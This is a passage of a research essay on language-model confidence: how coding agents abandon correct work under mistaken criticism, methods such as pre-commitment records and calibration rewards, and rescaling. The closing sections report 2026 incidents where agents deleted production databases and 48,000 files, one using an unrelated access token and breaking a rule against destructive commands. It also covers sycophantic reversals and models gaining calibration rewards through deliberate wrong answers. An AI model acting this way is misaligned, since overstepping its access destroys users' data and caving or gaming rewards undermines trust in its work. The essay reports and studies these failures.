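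Newer models from other companies also differ in how well they resist mistaken criticism. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem and had the student insist it was wrong. GPT-6 Astra upheld the solution in 96.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%. Even on problems they had solved themselves, models rejected between 1.6% and 50% of correct solutions, depending on the model. The student also claimed that a professor and the textbook's answer key disagreed with the solution, which would be good evidence if it were true. The study had no neutral question for comparison, and the models were defending someone else's work, so the results don't transfer directly to an agent's own patches.

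### A record made before the complaint

Bui's remedy, Thinking-in-Bets, is named after a book by Annie Duke, who advises people to write down what they believe, and why, before they learn how a decision turned out. At the end of each turn, before it sees the user's reply, the agent lists three to ten claims about its work. It gives each claim a probability and either cites evidence, such as a passing test, or says that it is guessing.

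The agent then receives the reply with this record and some rules. It should change only the parts of its work whose probability has fallen below 50%. If the user names no particular fault and every claim is still above 50%, it should ask what is wrong before editing anything. In the cookie session, an agent using the method had recorded 95% confidence that its class updated cookies correctly, citing a passing test. It kept the code and asked which case had failed, and all 153 tests still passed.

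Bui tested whether the timing matters by comparing versions of the method on 20 reports and calculations. Fifteen were correct and received mistaken criticism, while five had a real fault and received a valid correction. The table combines the results for all five models.

| Method | Correct work spoiled | Real faults fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 54.7% | 96% |
| Record written after the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
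| Record written before, without probabilities | 42.7% | 92% |
| Record written before, with probabilities | 12.0% | 92% |

The same kind of record helped far less when the agent wrote it after reading the complaint. According to Bui, the agent by then interprets its earlier checks in light of the objection, so it writes a weaker record in which it already accepts the objection.

But making the record early wasn't enough by itself, because an early record without probabilities did little better than a late one with them. The early version also had a different rule, which told the agent to change whatever the user's message contradicted. A user who says everything is wrong contradicts every claim, so this rule gives the agent little reason to keep its original claims.

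The rule may matter more than the record. In separate runs on the same reports, agents without a record spoiled 35 of the 75 correct reports. A plain instruction to stand firm unless the user offered new evidence reduced that to four, and the full method reduced it to zero. In patch review, the plain instruction also removed most of the false reversals, although the record usually removed more.

### The cost of standing firm

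An agent that ignored all criticism would never wrongly reverse a correct answer, so a fair test must also include valid criticism. Bui used 476 hard exam questions, half with a hint that wrongly challenged a correct answer and half with a hint that pointed to a real mistake. Four prompts told the models, with increasing force, not to back down. Stronger prompts made the models resist more of the mistaken hints but also reject more of the valid ones, because a general instruction to stand firm doesn't identify which answers are worth defending.

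Recording separate claims should help, because the agent can defend the parts it has tested and give way on the rest. But on the exam questions, the record scored only 0 to 2.4 points higher than the most forceful prompt across the four models tested. The score was the average of the share of correct answers kept and the share of wrong answers fixed. On SycEval, another set of questions, the record lowered the equivalent average in four of the five models.

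The coding results are also mixed. Gemini 3.5 Flash with the stand-firm instruction left its code unchanged after 6 of the 11 valid bug reports it received halfway through a task. With the record, it attempted a fix after all 11 valid reports, but the ordinary agent also did so after all 14 it received. The agent with the record and the ordinary agent each finished 6 of 17 tasks.

When reviewers challenged finished patches, the record stopped Gemini 3.8 Flash from making false reversals on requirements that its patch had met. But more valid reports also led to no edit, 10 of 26 compared with 4 of 24 without the record. The model still finished more tasks with the record (14 of 53) than without it (7 of 52).

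The method clearly did worse on a financial analysis test where the models worked from memory and more than 70% of the replies contained helpful corrections. Each figure is the share of tasks passed after the reply.

| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 66% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 74% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74% | 42% |
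| Gemini 4.0 Argon | 86% | 84% |

The smaller models often started from a wrong guess, and writing it down made them stick to it. Recording after the reply did no comparable harm here, the opposite of the result with the reports. Something similar may explain the results of the live coding sessions with mistaken criticism, where the record reduced unnecessary edits in four of the five models but three models finished fewer tasks. Bui suggests that the record can commit the agent to an unfinished draft before it has run any tests.

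Whether criticism helps overall also depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule. If a model's first answers are right with frequency $a$, and after a challenge it corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

Challenging a model's answers raises its accuracy only if its initial accuracy $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$, where $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects and $k$ is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 66% of a set of exam questions correctly. When a user said, without giving a reason, that the answer seemed wrong, the model corrected 43.2% of its mistakes and abandoned 13.6% of its right answers. Its accuracy rose by 5.7 points because it started below the break-even point of 76%.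 At the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose about eight points. The rates can change with the questions, though. On an easier set, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, and its accuracy again rose after the challenge.

The gain depended on giving the model enough tokens to reason. With replies limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected only 12.3% of its mistakes on the harder set, and its accuracy fell slightly. Lee also steered the model's activations to make it less likely to give in. When the model answered without reasoning, the strongest steering stopped it from abandoning right answers but also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

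Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same trade-off in much stronger models. When a user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the suggestion came from a credible source, such as a textbook, the figures were 27% and 98%. On half the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 also missed useful corrections by resisting. Prompts that discouraged agreement with users made the models less responsive to credible sources too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a 2026 paper, reports that training methods often have the same problem.

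### A wish to agree, or confidence without an anchor

One explanation for false reversals is that training has taught models to agree with people. Another is that a model's confidence isn't tied firmly enough to the checks it has already made, so that any objection can shift it. Bayes' rule helps to separate the two. In an appendix, Bui writes it in terms of log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the work is right divided by the probability that it is wrong:

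$$\log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{checks, reply})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{checks, reply})} = \log\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{checks})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{checks})} + \log\frac{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{right, checks})}{P(\text{reply}\mid\text{wrong, checks})}$$

The first term on the right is the confidence that the model's own checks justify, and the second is what the user's reply adds. Suppose an agent is 95% sure its code is correct after running its tests, odds of 19 to 1, and users are three times as likely to complain when code is faulty as when it is correct. A complaint should reduce the odds to about 6 to 1, or 86%. A model biased towards agreeing gives the complaint more weight than this. A model whose confidence isn't stable starts from less than 95%, because the complaint has changed how it interprets its own tests.

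Training probably plays a part. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), which studies unnecessary edits by coding agents, cites work by Sharma and colleagues showing that the human ratings used in training can reward agreement. *BASIL* (2025) found that models shift toward users' views by more than the evidence justifies. In Shapira's experiments, an unsupported claim swayed models more when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party.

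But a wish to please the user can't easily explain the rest of Shapira and colleagues' results. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly followed the source. Telling models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference to how often they adopted the user's mistake, and a control task confirmed that they understood who would see their answers. These results are good evidence against deliberate flattery, though a model that learned to agree with users in training could keep doing so even when the user won't see its answer.

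Kumaran and colleagues also doubt that sycophancy fully explains the over-reaction. They expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement as well as disagreement, whereas theirs overweighted only disagreement. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that already agrees with its adviser can please it without changing anything. Their better evidence is that the effect occurred when the adviser was another language model.

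Some results fit both explanations. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" reversed 20% of GPT-5.2's correct answers, though from a sample of only 20. Criticism of the model's reasoning caused no reversals unless the prompt also said that the model had been wrong. Being told it was wrong caused the reversals, but a model might accept that verdict either to be agreeable or because it took the verdict as strong evidence.

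Bui's timing experiment is the most direct support for the idea that confidence lacks an anchor. If agents were merely agreeing with their critics, an earlier record of their checks should have made little difference. However, Gemma became 21 points more confident just from seeing its own answer, and Bui's agents saw a list of their own earlier claims. The record may therefore work because a model's bias towards its own words offsets its excessive reaction to criticism. That would explain why agents kept wrong guesses in the finance test, and why adding the evidence to the claims and probabilities often brought no further improvement.

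Attributing the record to another model would help to separate these possibilities, since Gemma's bias towards its first answer disappeared when that answer was attributed to another model. If the record still prevented false reversals, the checks listed in it would probably be the reason.

The evidence so far fits a general tendency to give objections too much weight better than a specific tendency to please the user. Training on human ratings could still be what causes models to overweight objections. Kumaran and colleagues suggest testing this directly by repeating their experiment on models without such training.

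## Whether confidence can be corrected by training or rescaling

If models overstate their confidence because training never penalized them for it, developers should be able to fix this by changing the reward. Right-or-wrong grading encourages guessing, so grading that takes confidence into account might encourage honest estimates. The opposing view is that correction only shifts the estimates. If nothing in a model separates its working patches from its broken ones, an adjustment may bring the average estimate down to the true success rate, but it can't show a reviewer which patches to check. Both views are compatible with a lower ECE, so the better test is whether AUROC also rises.

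### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried the most direct repair. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model normally earns 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Damani and colleagues also had the model state a confidence $q$, and they subtracted the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome $y$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

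$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score of a single answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

To see how the penalty works, suppose a model succeeds 35% of the time but always states 73%, the averages for GPT-5.2-Codex's finished patches in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. Each success costs it $0.27^2 = 0.073$ and each failure $0.73^2 = 0.533$, so the average cost is

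$$0.35\times0.073 + 0.65\times0.533 \approx 0.372$$

If its stated confidence is 35% instead, the penalty is higher for each success (0.423) but much lower for each failure (0.123), and the average penalty falls to 0.228, the lowest for any stated confidence.

A model could also avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0%. If the reward consisted only of the Brier penalty, this would cost nothing and would beat an honest 35%. The point for a right answer removes the temptation. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

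$$E[R] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when $q = p$. It then equals $p^2$, which grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. The answer with an honestly stated confidence of 35% scores about 0.12 points on average, while the deliberate error scores zero.

This doesn't work with every penalty that favors honest estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. The average penalty for an honest 35% is 0.65, more than the 0.35 points the model can expect for being right, so a deliberate error again scores higher. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit some rewards in this way and derives the conditions that prevent it. Rewards built on the confidence thresholds of Kalai and colleagues meet those conditions.

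### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and math.

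| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward, token probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
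| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the ordinary reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA but left its stated confidence no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy.

The third row of the table shows that, after ordinary training, the model's token probabilities already ranked its HotpotQA answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. So on familiar kinds of question, the improvement from RLCR may mostly have come from teaching the model to state information it already had, as the third view of self-knowledge would predict. On the other sets, RLCR did better than token probabilities, 0.68 against 0.60.

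RLCR's calibration carried over to unfamiliar questions less well than its discrimination did. Its ECE of 0.21 on those questions is much better than 0.46 but still poor, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge. When they sampled several answers to one question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the prompt's instruction to analyze uncertainty before giving a number. Adding that instruction to the ordinarily trained model only lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without any analysis.

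Training on 15,000 math problems gave weaker results. RLCR's AUROC was 0.67 on math and 0.60 on other subjects, while a separate classifier reached 0.78 on math. When the model first learned to imitate written analyses of uncertainty, its AUROC on math also rose to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The reward favors the true probability over every other number, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model learns only from the numbers it tries. A model that always says 90% or 95% never receives the higher reward that 35% would bring. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that even after RLCR, stated confidence clusters at a few values, which are the same for right and wrong answers. It attributes this to writing confidence as text, and proposes reading a number directly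 from the network and training that instead.

### Training toward a measured success rate

A single right or wrong answer is a noisy signal of how likely the model was to succeed. *From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses ten answers to each question instead. Its method, CogAlign, rewards a model for stating a confidence close to a target and adds a small bonus for a right answer.

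The target is the share of the ten answers that are right, adjusted for how much the wrong answers vary. If all ten are wrong, the target is 0% when they all differ and 25% when they are all the same, because the model then seems to hold a firm but false belief. When some answers are right, scattered errors raise the target slightly, since no single wrong answer competes strongly with the right one.

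Li and colleagues used CogAlign to train Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on trivia and common-sense questions. On four sets of questions from other domains, the average ECE fell from 0.254 to about 0.06, and the average AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. Accuracy changed little. Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that uses a logarithmic penalty, averaged an ECE of 0.095 and an AUROC of 0.645 on the same tests. So most of the improvement seems to come from simply rewarding accurate confidence, rather than from CogAlign's more elaborate target.

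CogAlign's training target is also questionable for a developer who wants to catch errors. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a measured success rate of zero, yet CogAlign trains it to state 25% confidence. That figure describes the model's confidence better than its reliability, and sampling already misses mistakes that the model repeats consistently.

An experiment on a smaller model shows how easily such training can fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Jon-Paul Cacioli registered a plan in advance to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence based on how many of ten sampled answers were right. The model should learn to say 95% if all ten were right and 5% if none were. To avoid teaching the model false answers, the plan kept only questions whose most common sampled answer was right.

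The training lowered the model's AUROC on new trivia questions from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 of the 2,000 questions, including nearly all those with a low target, so the model learned to output 95% almost every time.

Cacioli then dropped the filter, a change that wasn't in the registered plan, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled confidence targets scored 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not just from practice with the format. Accuracy was again about 50%. On exam questions the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

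The retrained model discriminated well but was poorly calibrated. Its confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%, and it was right 22.3% of the time at 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%. Rescaling could easily fix this by replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77%. The Brier score would then be about 0.175, compared with 0.25 for always giving the overall success rate.

The targets count how many of the model's own samples were right. This requires an answer key, although the paper describes the targets as using no outside information about correctness. The model therefore learned from its record of successes and failures, much as the models in the other experiments did. The information it needed was largely present in its activations before this training, since a probe on the activations just after the answer had an AUROC of 0.805.

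### What Platt and temperature scaling do

Rescaling leaves the model alone and changes only its scores. Let $s$ be the log-odds of the original confidence, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one positive number, $T$. Platt scaling multiplies them by $a$ and adds $b$:

$$\hat p_{\text{temperature}} = \sigma(s/T), \qquad \hat p_{\text{Platt}} = \sigma(as+b)$$

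In both cases, someone chooses the constants that best fit a set of past scores and outcomes.

Suppose an agent assigns a 90% chance of passing to some patches, of which 40% pass, and 70% to others, of which 30% pass. Platt scaling with $a \approx 0.33$ and $b \approx -1.12$ turns 90% into 40% and 70% into 30%, so the agent's confidence matches the pass rate in both groups. Temperature scaling can't do this, because a high temperature pulls estimates toward 50% but can't move any across it. It therefore suits a model that is right more often than not, but not an agent that fails most of its tasks while giving every one a better than 50% chance of success.

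If $a$ is positive, neither method changes the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays the same. Rescaling could therefore bring GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE close to zero without helping to find any more bugs.

### When passing and failing programs look alike

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measured how much overconfident failure remains once confidence scores are at the right overall level. They tested four open code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on short Python tasks, mostly using token probabilities to measure confidence.

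The average token probability was usually above 0.90 for both passing and failing programs. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama averaged 0.956 on the programs that failed and 0.943 on those that passed. Overall, 6.5% of its programs passed, but none of the more than one hundred programs in its most confident tenth did, so selecting by confidence would have been worse than selecting at random.

Platt scaling made the Brier scores far better. The table compares them with the score from always stating the model's pass rate.

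| Model and benchmark | Before | After Platt scaling | Always stating the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.248 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 0.856 | 0.061 | 0.061 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.659 | 0.164 | 0.164 |

After rescaling, the confidence scores were almost exactly as useful as giving every item in the benchmark the same score. Even with a more flexible rescaling method, the best result for any model and measure was only 4.1% better than that baseline.

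Other measures of uncertainty didn't solve the problem. Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 measures that use the finished program or several samples of it, and six that use only the prompt. On two benchmarks, the best of the 17 had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, but the best measure varied by model and benchmark. A threshold that works for one model or kind of task may therefore fail on another.

These results are strong evidence against relying on token probabilities in small code models, but they don't show that the models lack information about whether their code is correct. In two of the models, activations spread over more directions when the program failed than when it passed. This is only a hint that the information is there, partly because activations also spread over more directions for longer programs, and harder tasks may need longer programs.

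*Beyond Confidence* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap between calibration and usefulness in models that classify existing code as defective or vulnerable. Rescaling often improved calibration scores but did not consistently improve decisions about which predictions to accept and which to pass to a person. ECE averages calibration error across all confidence levels, while a team that accepts only high-confidence predictions cares mainly about errors among those predictions.

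### Looking at the least likely token

Averaging token probabilities may itself lose information when a model edits code, because most tokens in a revision are copied from the original. If the model gives every token in a 200-token revision a probability of 0.99, the average is 0.99. If it instead gives 0.30 to the one token that decides whether a loop stops in time, the average drops only to 0.987, while the lowest token probability drops to 0.30.

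In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this lowest probability as the confidence score. They tested 14 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on repairing bugs, repairing vulnerabilities and acting on code reviewers' comments.

In bug repair, Platt scaling of the average token probability failed for five of the 14 models, giving every revision nearly the same confidence. Scaling the lowest token probability instead gave a much wider range of estimates, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.07. It also better distinguished revisions that matched the developer's fix from those that didn't. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B matched the fix 28.8% of the time, so always stating that rate would give a Brier score of 0.205, while scaling the lowest token probability gave 0.14 (lower is better). All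 14 models beat the equivalent baseline, by roughly 6% to 32%.

Lin and colleagues also fitted separate Platt curves to groups of similar revisions, since one curve may not suit every kind of task. This local Platt scaling made little difference to bug repair but helped with review comments, which are more varied. For CodeLlama-70B, ECE on that task fell from 0.21 to 0.10. The gain may be somewhat overstated because they chose the grouping settings that worked best on the test tasks, though they found that a fifth to two-fifths of those tasks were enough to choose good settings.

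A developer could use the result to withhold low-confidence revisions. In bug repair, CodeLlama-70B matched the original developer's fix 40.5% of the time, and rescaled average probabilities never exceeded 44%. With the finer method, a developer could set a threshold as high as 73% and expect at least about 73% of the remaining revisions to match.

The benefit depends heavily on what counts as correct, though. In bug repair, a revision had to match the developer's exactly, apart from spacing. When there is one standard way to write a fix, the model tends to give each token a high probability and is also likely to match the developer's version, so the score may partly measure how conventional the fix is. In vulnerability repair, the researchers also counted a revision as correct if a security checker raised no alarm. By that looser standard, the method beat the baseline by at most about 7%,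 even with local scaling. On review comments, which allow many good solutions, the ordinary averages ranked the revisions better than the lowest probability did.

A better score can recover information that averaging hides, and rescaling can then turn that score into a usable probability. But this evidence comes from short revisions that a model wrote in one pass. In a patch across several files, the least likely token may just be one of several reasonable variable names.

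### Which gains are in discrimination

A rise in AUROC can mean that a model has become better at recognizing either hard tasks or bad attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separated the two in multi-step agents. The agents, built on Qwen2.5-7B, did household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), played text games (TextWorld) and shopped in a simulated online store (WebShop). At each step, the agent stated its chance of eventually succeeding, and its reward depended on how this number compared with the final outcome.

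The first experiment used recordings of an untrained agent:

| AUROC for eventual success | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and length of output alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Stated confidence after training, adjusted for step and length | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

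On two of the three tasks, how far the agent had got and how much it had written predicted success better than the trained confidence did, probably because failing agents keep going until they run out of steps. The last row shows that the agent had learned something more, since the same adjustment left the untrained confidence near chance.

When Hathidara trained a live agent in ALFWorld, the agent's ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the agent could recognize many of the tasks it was going to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing successful from failing attempts at the same task. Confidence like this would help a developer decide which bugs to give to an agent, but would be much less useful for choosing among several patches for the same bug.

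The other training experiments don't make this separation, so part of their gain may also come from recognizing hard questions. But training raised AUROC by about 0.1 to 0.2 in most of the question-answering tests, so it did more than shift the confidence scores. Rescaling improves only calibration, and only while new tasks resemble the old ones, so the pessimistic position is right about rescaling but too pessimistic about training.

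None of these four training experiments involved patches, so it is uncertain whether the gains in discrimination extend to code. Rathnasuriya and Yang suggest training on passing and failing programs written for the same task. Because task difficulty would be the same for both, a model could earn a higher reward only by noticing what was wrong with the code.

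## What a confident mistake costs when the change is large or cannot be undone

A model's confidence needs to be more accurate when a mistake would do more harm. A developer who discards a patch because it fails its tests has lost a few minutes, but if an agent deletes the only copy of a company's bookings, nobody may be able to get them back.

### When a change is worth making

The rule for optional edits applies to any action that brings a benefit $B$ if it goes right and a loss $L$ if it goes wrong. With a chance of success $p$, the action has an expected value of $pB-(1-p)L$ and is worth taking only if

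$$p>\frac{L}{L+B}$$

When the benefit of a successful change equals the loss from a failed one, a change is worth making only if its probability of success is above 50%. In Kaddour's study, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated its chance of success at 73% on average but succeeded 35% of the time. In units of the benefit $B$, that estimate implies an average gain of $0.73-0.27=0.46$ per change, but the actual average is $0.35-0.65=-0.30$. If the model acted on its average estimate, it would make every change, although it would do better to make none.

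If the loss is 20 times the benefit, the threshold rises to $20/21$, or about 95%. A model that states 73% would now decline, so its overconfidence does no harm if it follows the rule. The harmful errors are small ones near the top of the scale. For a model that states 97% and is right 90% of the time, the average net benefit per action is $0.97-0.03\times20=+0.37$ according to its stated confidence, but $0.90-0.10\times20=-1.10$ according to its actual accuracy. Its confidence is only seven points too high, but it loses more than three times as much per action as the first model, whose confidence was 38 points too high.

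High thresholds are also hard to check. To establish with 95% confidence that a kind of action succeeds more than 95% of the time, someone would need to see about 60 attempts without a failure. If the loss is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold is 99.9%, and the number of attempts needed without a failure rises to about 3,000. The SWE-bench experiments on agents' confidence used 100 and 499 tasks.

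The rule also requires an estimate of the loss. An agent that mistakes a live database for a scratch copy will set its threshold far too low, even if it judges its chance of success accurately.

### Fifty parts that all have to work

Small errors of confidence, which already add up over ten optional edits, add up much further over fifty. If a change has fifty independent parts, each of which is right 98% of the time, the chance that all fifty are right is

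$$0.98^{50}\approx0.36$$

A model that believes each part is right 99.5% of the time expects

$$0.995^{50}\approx0.78$$

A 1.5-point overestimate of the model's accuracy on each part becomes a 42-point overestimate for the whole change. If a correct change gains as much as a wrong one loses, the model expects to gain an average of 0.56 per change but actually loses 0.27. For the whole change to reach the 95% threshold, each part would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

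The 36% figure is calculated as if parts fail independently, but in real code they often don't. One misunderstanding can break ten parts. Faults then cluster in fewer changes, and the chance that everything works is higher than 36%, up to 98% if the parts either all work or all fail. But two parts that each work alone can conflict, which lowers that chance. The example also treats a change with one faulty part as a complete failure, which is too harsh when the fault is minor.

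Tests and review improve the odds. If tests catch four out of five faulty parts and the agent repairs those correctly, each part has a 99.6% chance of being right and the whole change has an 82% chance. Splitting the work into five patches of ten parts lets the developer find each fault sooner and redo less, though it doesn't by itself raise the chance of a flawless result. But tests miss some faults, and much of the code that seemed unneeded in Goel's tests still changed what the program did.

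Tests and review reduce the loss only if they come before the change takes effect. A developer can run a patch on a copy of the code and throw the copy away, but cannot undo a command that deletes the original. In 2026, several developers reported that their agents had run such a command.

### The PocketOS database, April

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, which is a separate place for trying out changes. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated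 file and sent the deletion command, which took nine seconds.

The volume held the production database, which customers depended on. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The backups he could see disappeared along with the data, and the newest remaining backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

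Crane wrote this account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Three days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that the backups were stored in the same volume as the data and that every token had full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the company also kept disaster backups elsewhere, that the deletion only made these look unavailable, and that narrower tokens existed. But Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through its website, but no time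 if a program sent the same command directly. It now allows 48 hours in both cases.

### The database used as scratch space, July

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the second case to July 28. A developer had given Claude Opus 5 direct access to a personal website's live database and let it repair the database's structure on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool that plans such repairs by replaying the project's earlier changes in a disposable "shadow" database.

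Will Madden of Prisma explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026) that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent supplied the live database's address as the shadow database's address. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that this reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared entirely because the project's outdated change history didn't include them.

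The developer complained on Reddit that the agent had wiped the database within ten minutes, something weaker models had never done on the same project. Backups restored part of the content, and the developer recovered or rebuilt most of the rest.

### The files behind 614 junctions, September

The third developer was repairing software that analyzes historical stock options. The agent, Claude Code, had instructions to work on copies and leave the original files alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, called the mirror.

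*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent that wrote its own script to delete an old mirror because an existing script couldn't update the mirror in place. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror and 48,218 to the project.

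The deletion also affected the folder where Git, the program that tracks changes to code, keeps its history. Git could still list thousands of file names but had lost the contents needed to restore the files. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere, and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* calls the file history unrecoverable. The numbers come from the developer, and nobody has confirmed them independently. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the original Reddit post is gone.

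Ten successes out of eleven is a 91% success rate, which would be excellent for ordinary patches. But if each success was worth $B$ and the failure did $20B$ of harm, the developer ended up $10B$ worse off than without the agent.

Users have reported similar accidents with other companies' models. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of OpenAI's Codex describes losing about 240 GB after remapping personal folders to another drive. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro wiped a database while trying to reset a password. Individual complaints like these leave out the deletions that went as intended, so they can't show how often agents make such mistakes or which company's agents make the most.

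### What the agents said afterward

The accounts of the three main cases don't mention any agent stating a probability before it acted, but they do quote what the agents wrote after the damage was done.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless asked. Crane presents this as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details that the chatbot itself reported, with good reason. By then the agent had seen the outcome and was answering an angry question, and models tend to give criticism too much weight. In Lindsey's experiments, researchers could even get a model to accept a word they had inserted as one it had intended.

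If the explanation is accurate, the agent may have been nearly certain that the volume belonged only to staging, in which case it was overconfident and better calibration would help. Or it may have had real doubts and gone ahead anyway, a problem that better calibration would not help with.

The July case is ambiguous in another way. Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. But the agent could have run the same command, `prisma migrate diff`, if it had known which database it was using and had not taken into account that Prisma would empty it. The command's name sounds like a harmless comparison.

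In the September case, the agent could have been right to expect its script to remove the old mirror, because the script did. But the script also removed other things. An agent therefore needs to estimate both whether the task will succeed and whether the action will damage anything outside the task. None of the calibration studies of code described above included the second estimate.

Abdelwahab argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. The other two cases don't fit this well, because in both the agent reported its mistake honestly, though too late to prevent the loss. In July, the agent stopped work to check for damage, then told the developer that the database was gone and that it was to blame. In September, the agent wrote, "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something."

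### The case for better calibration

In all three cases, a cheap check would probably have revealed the problem.

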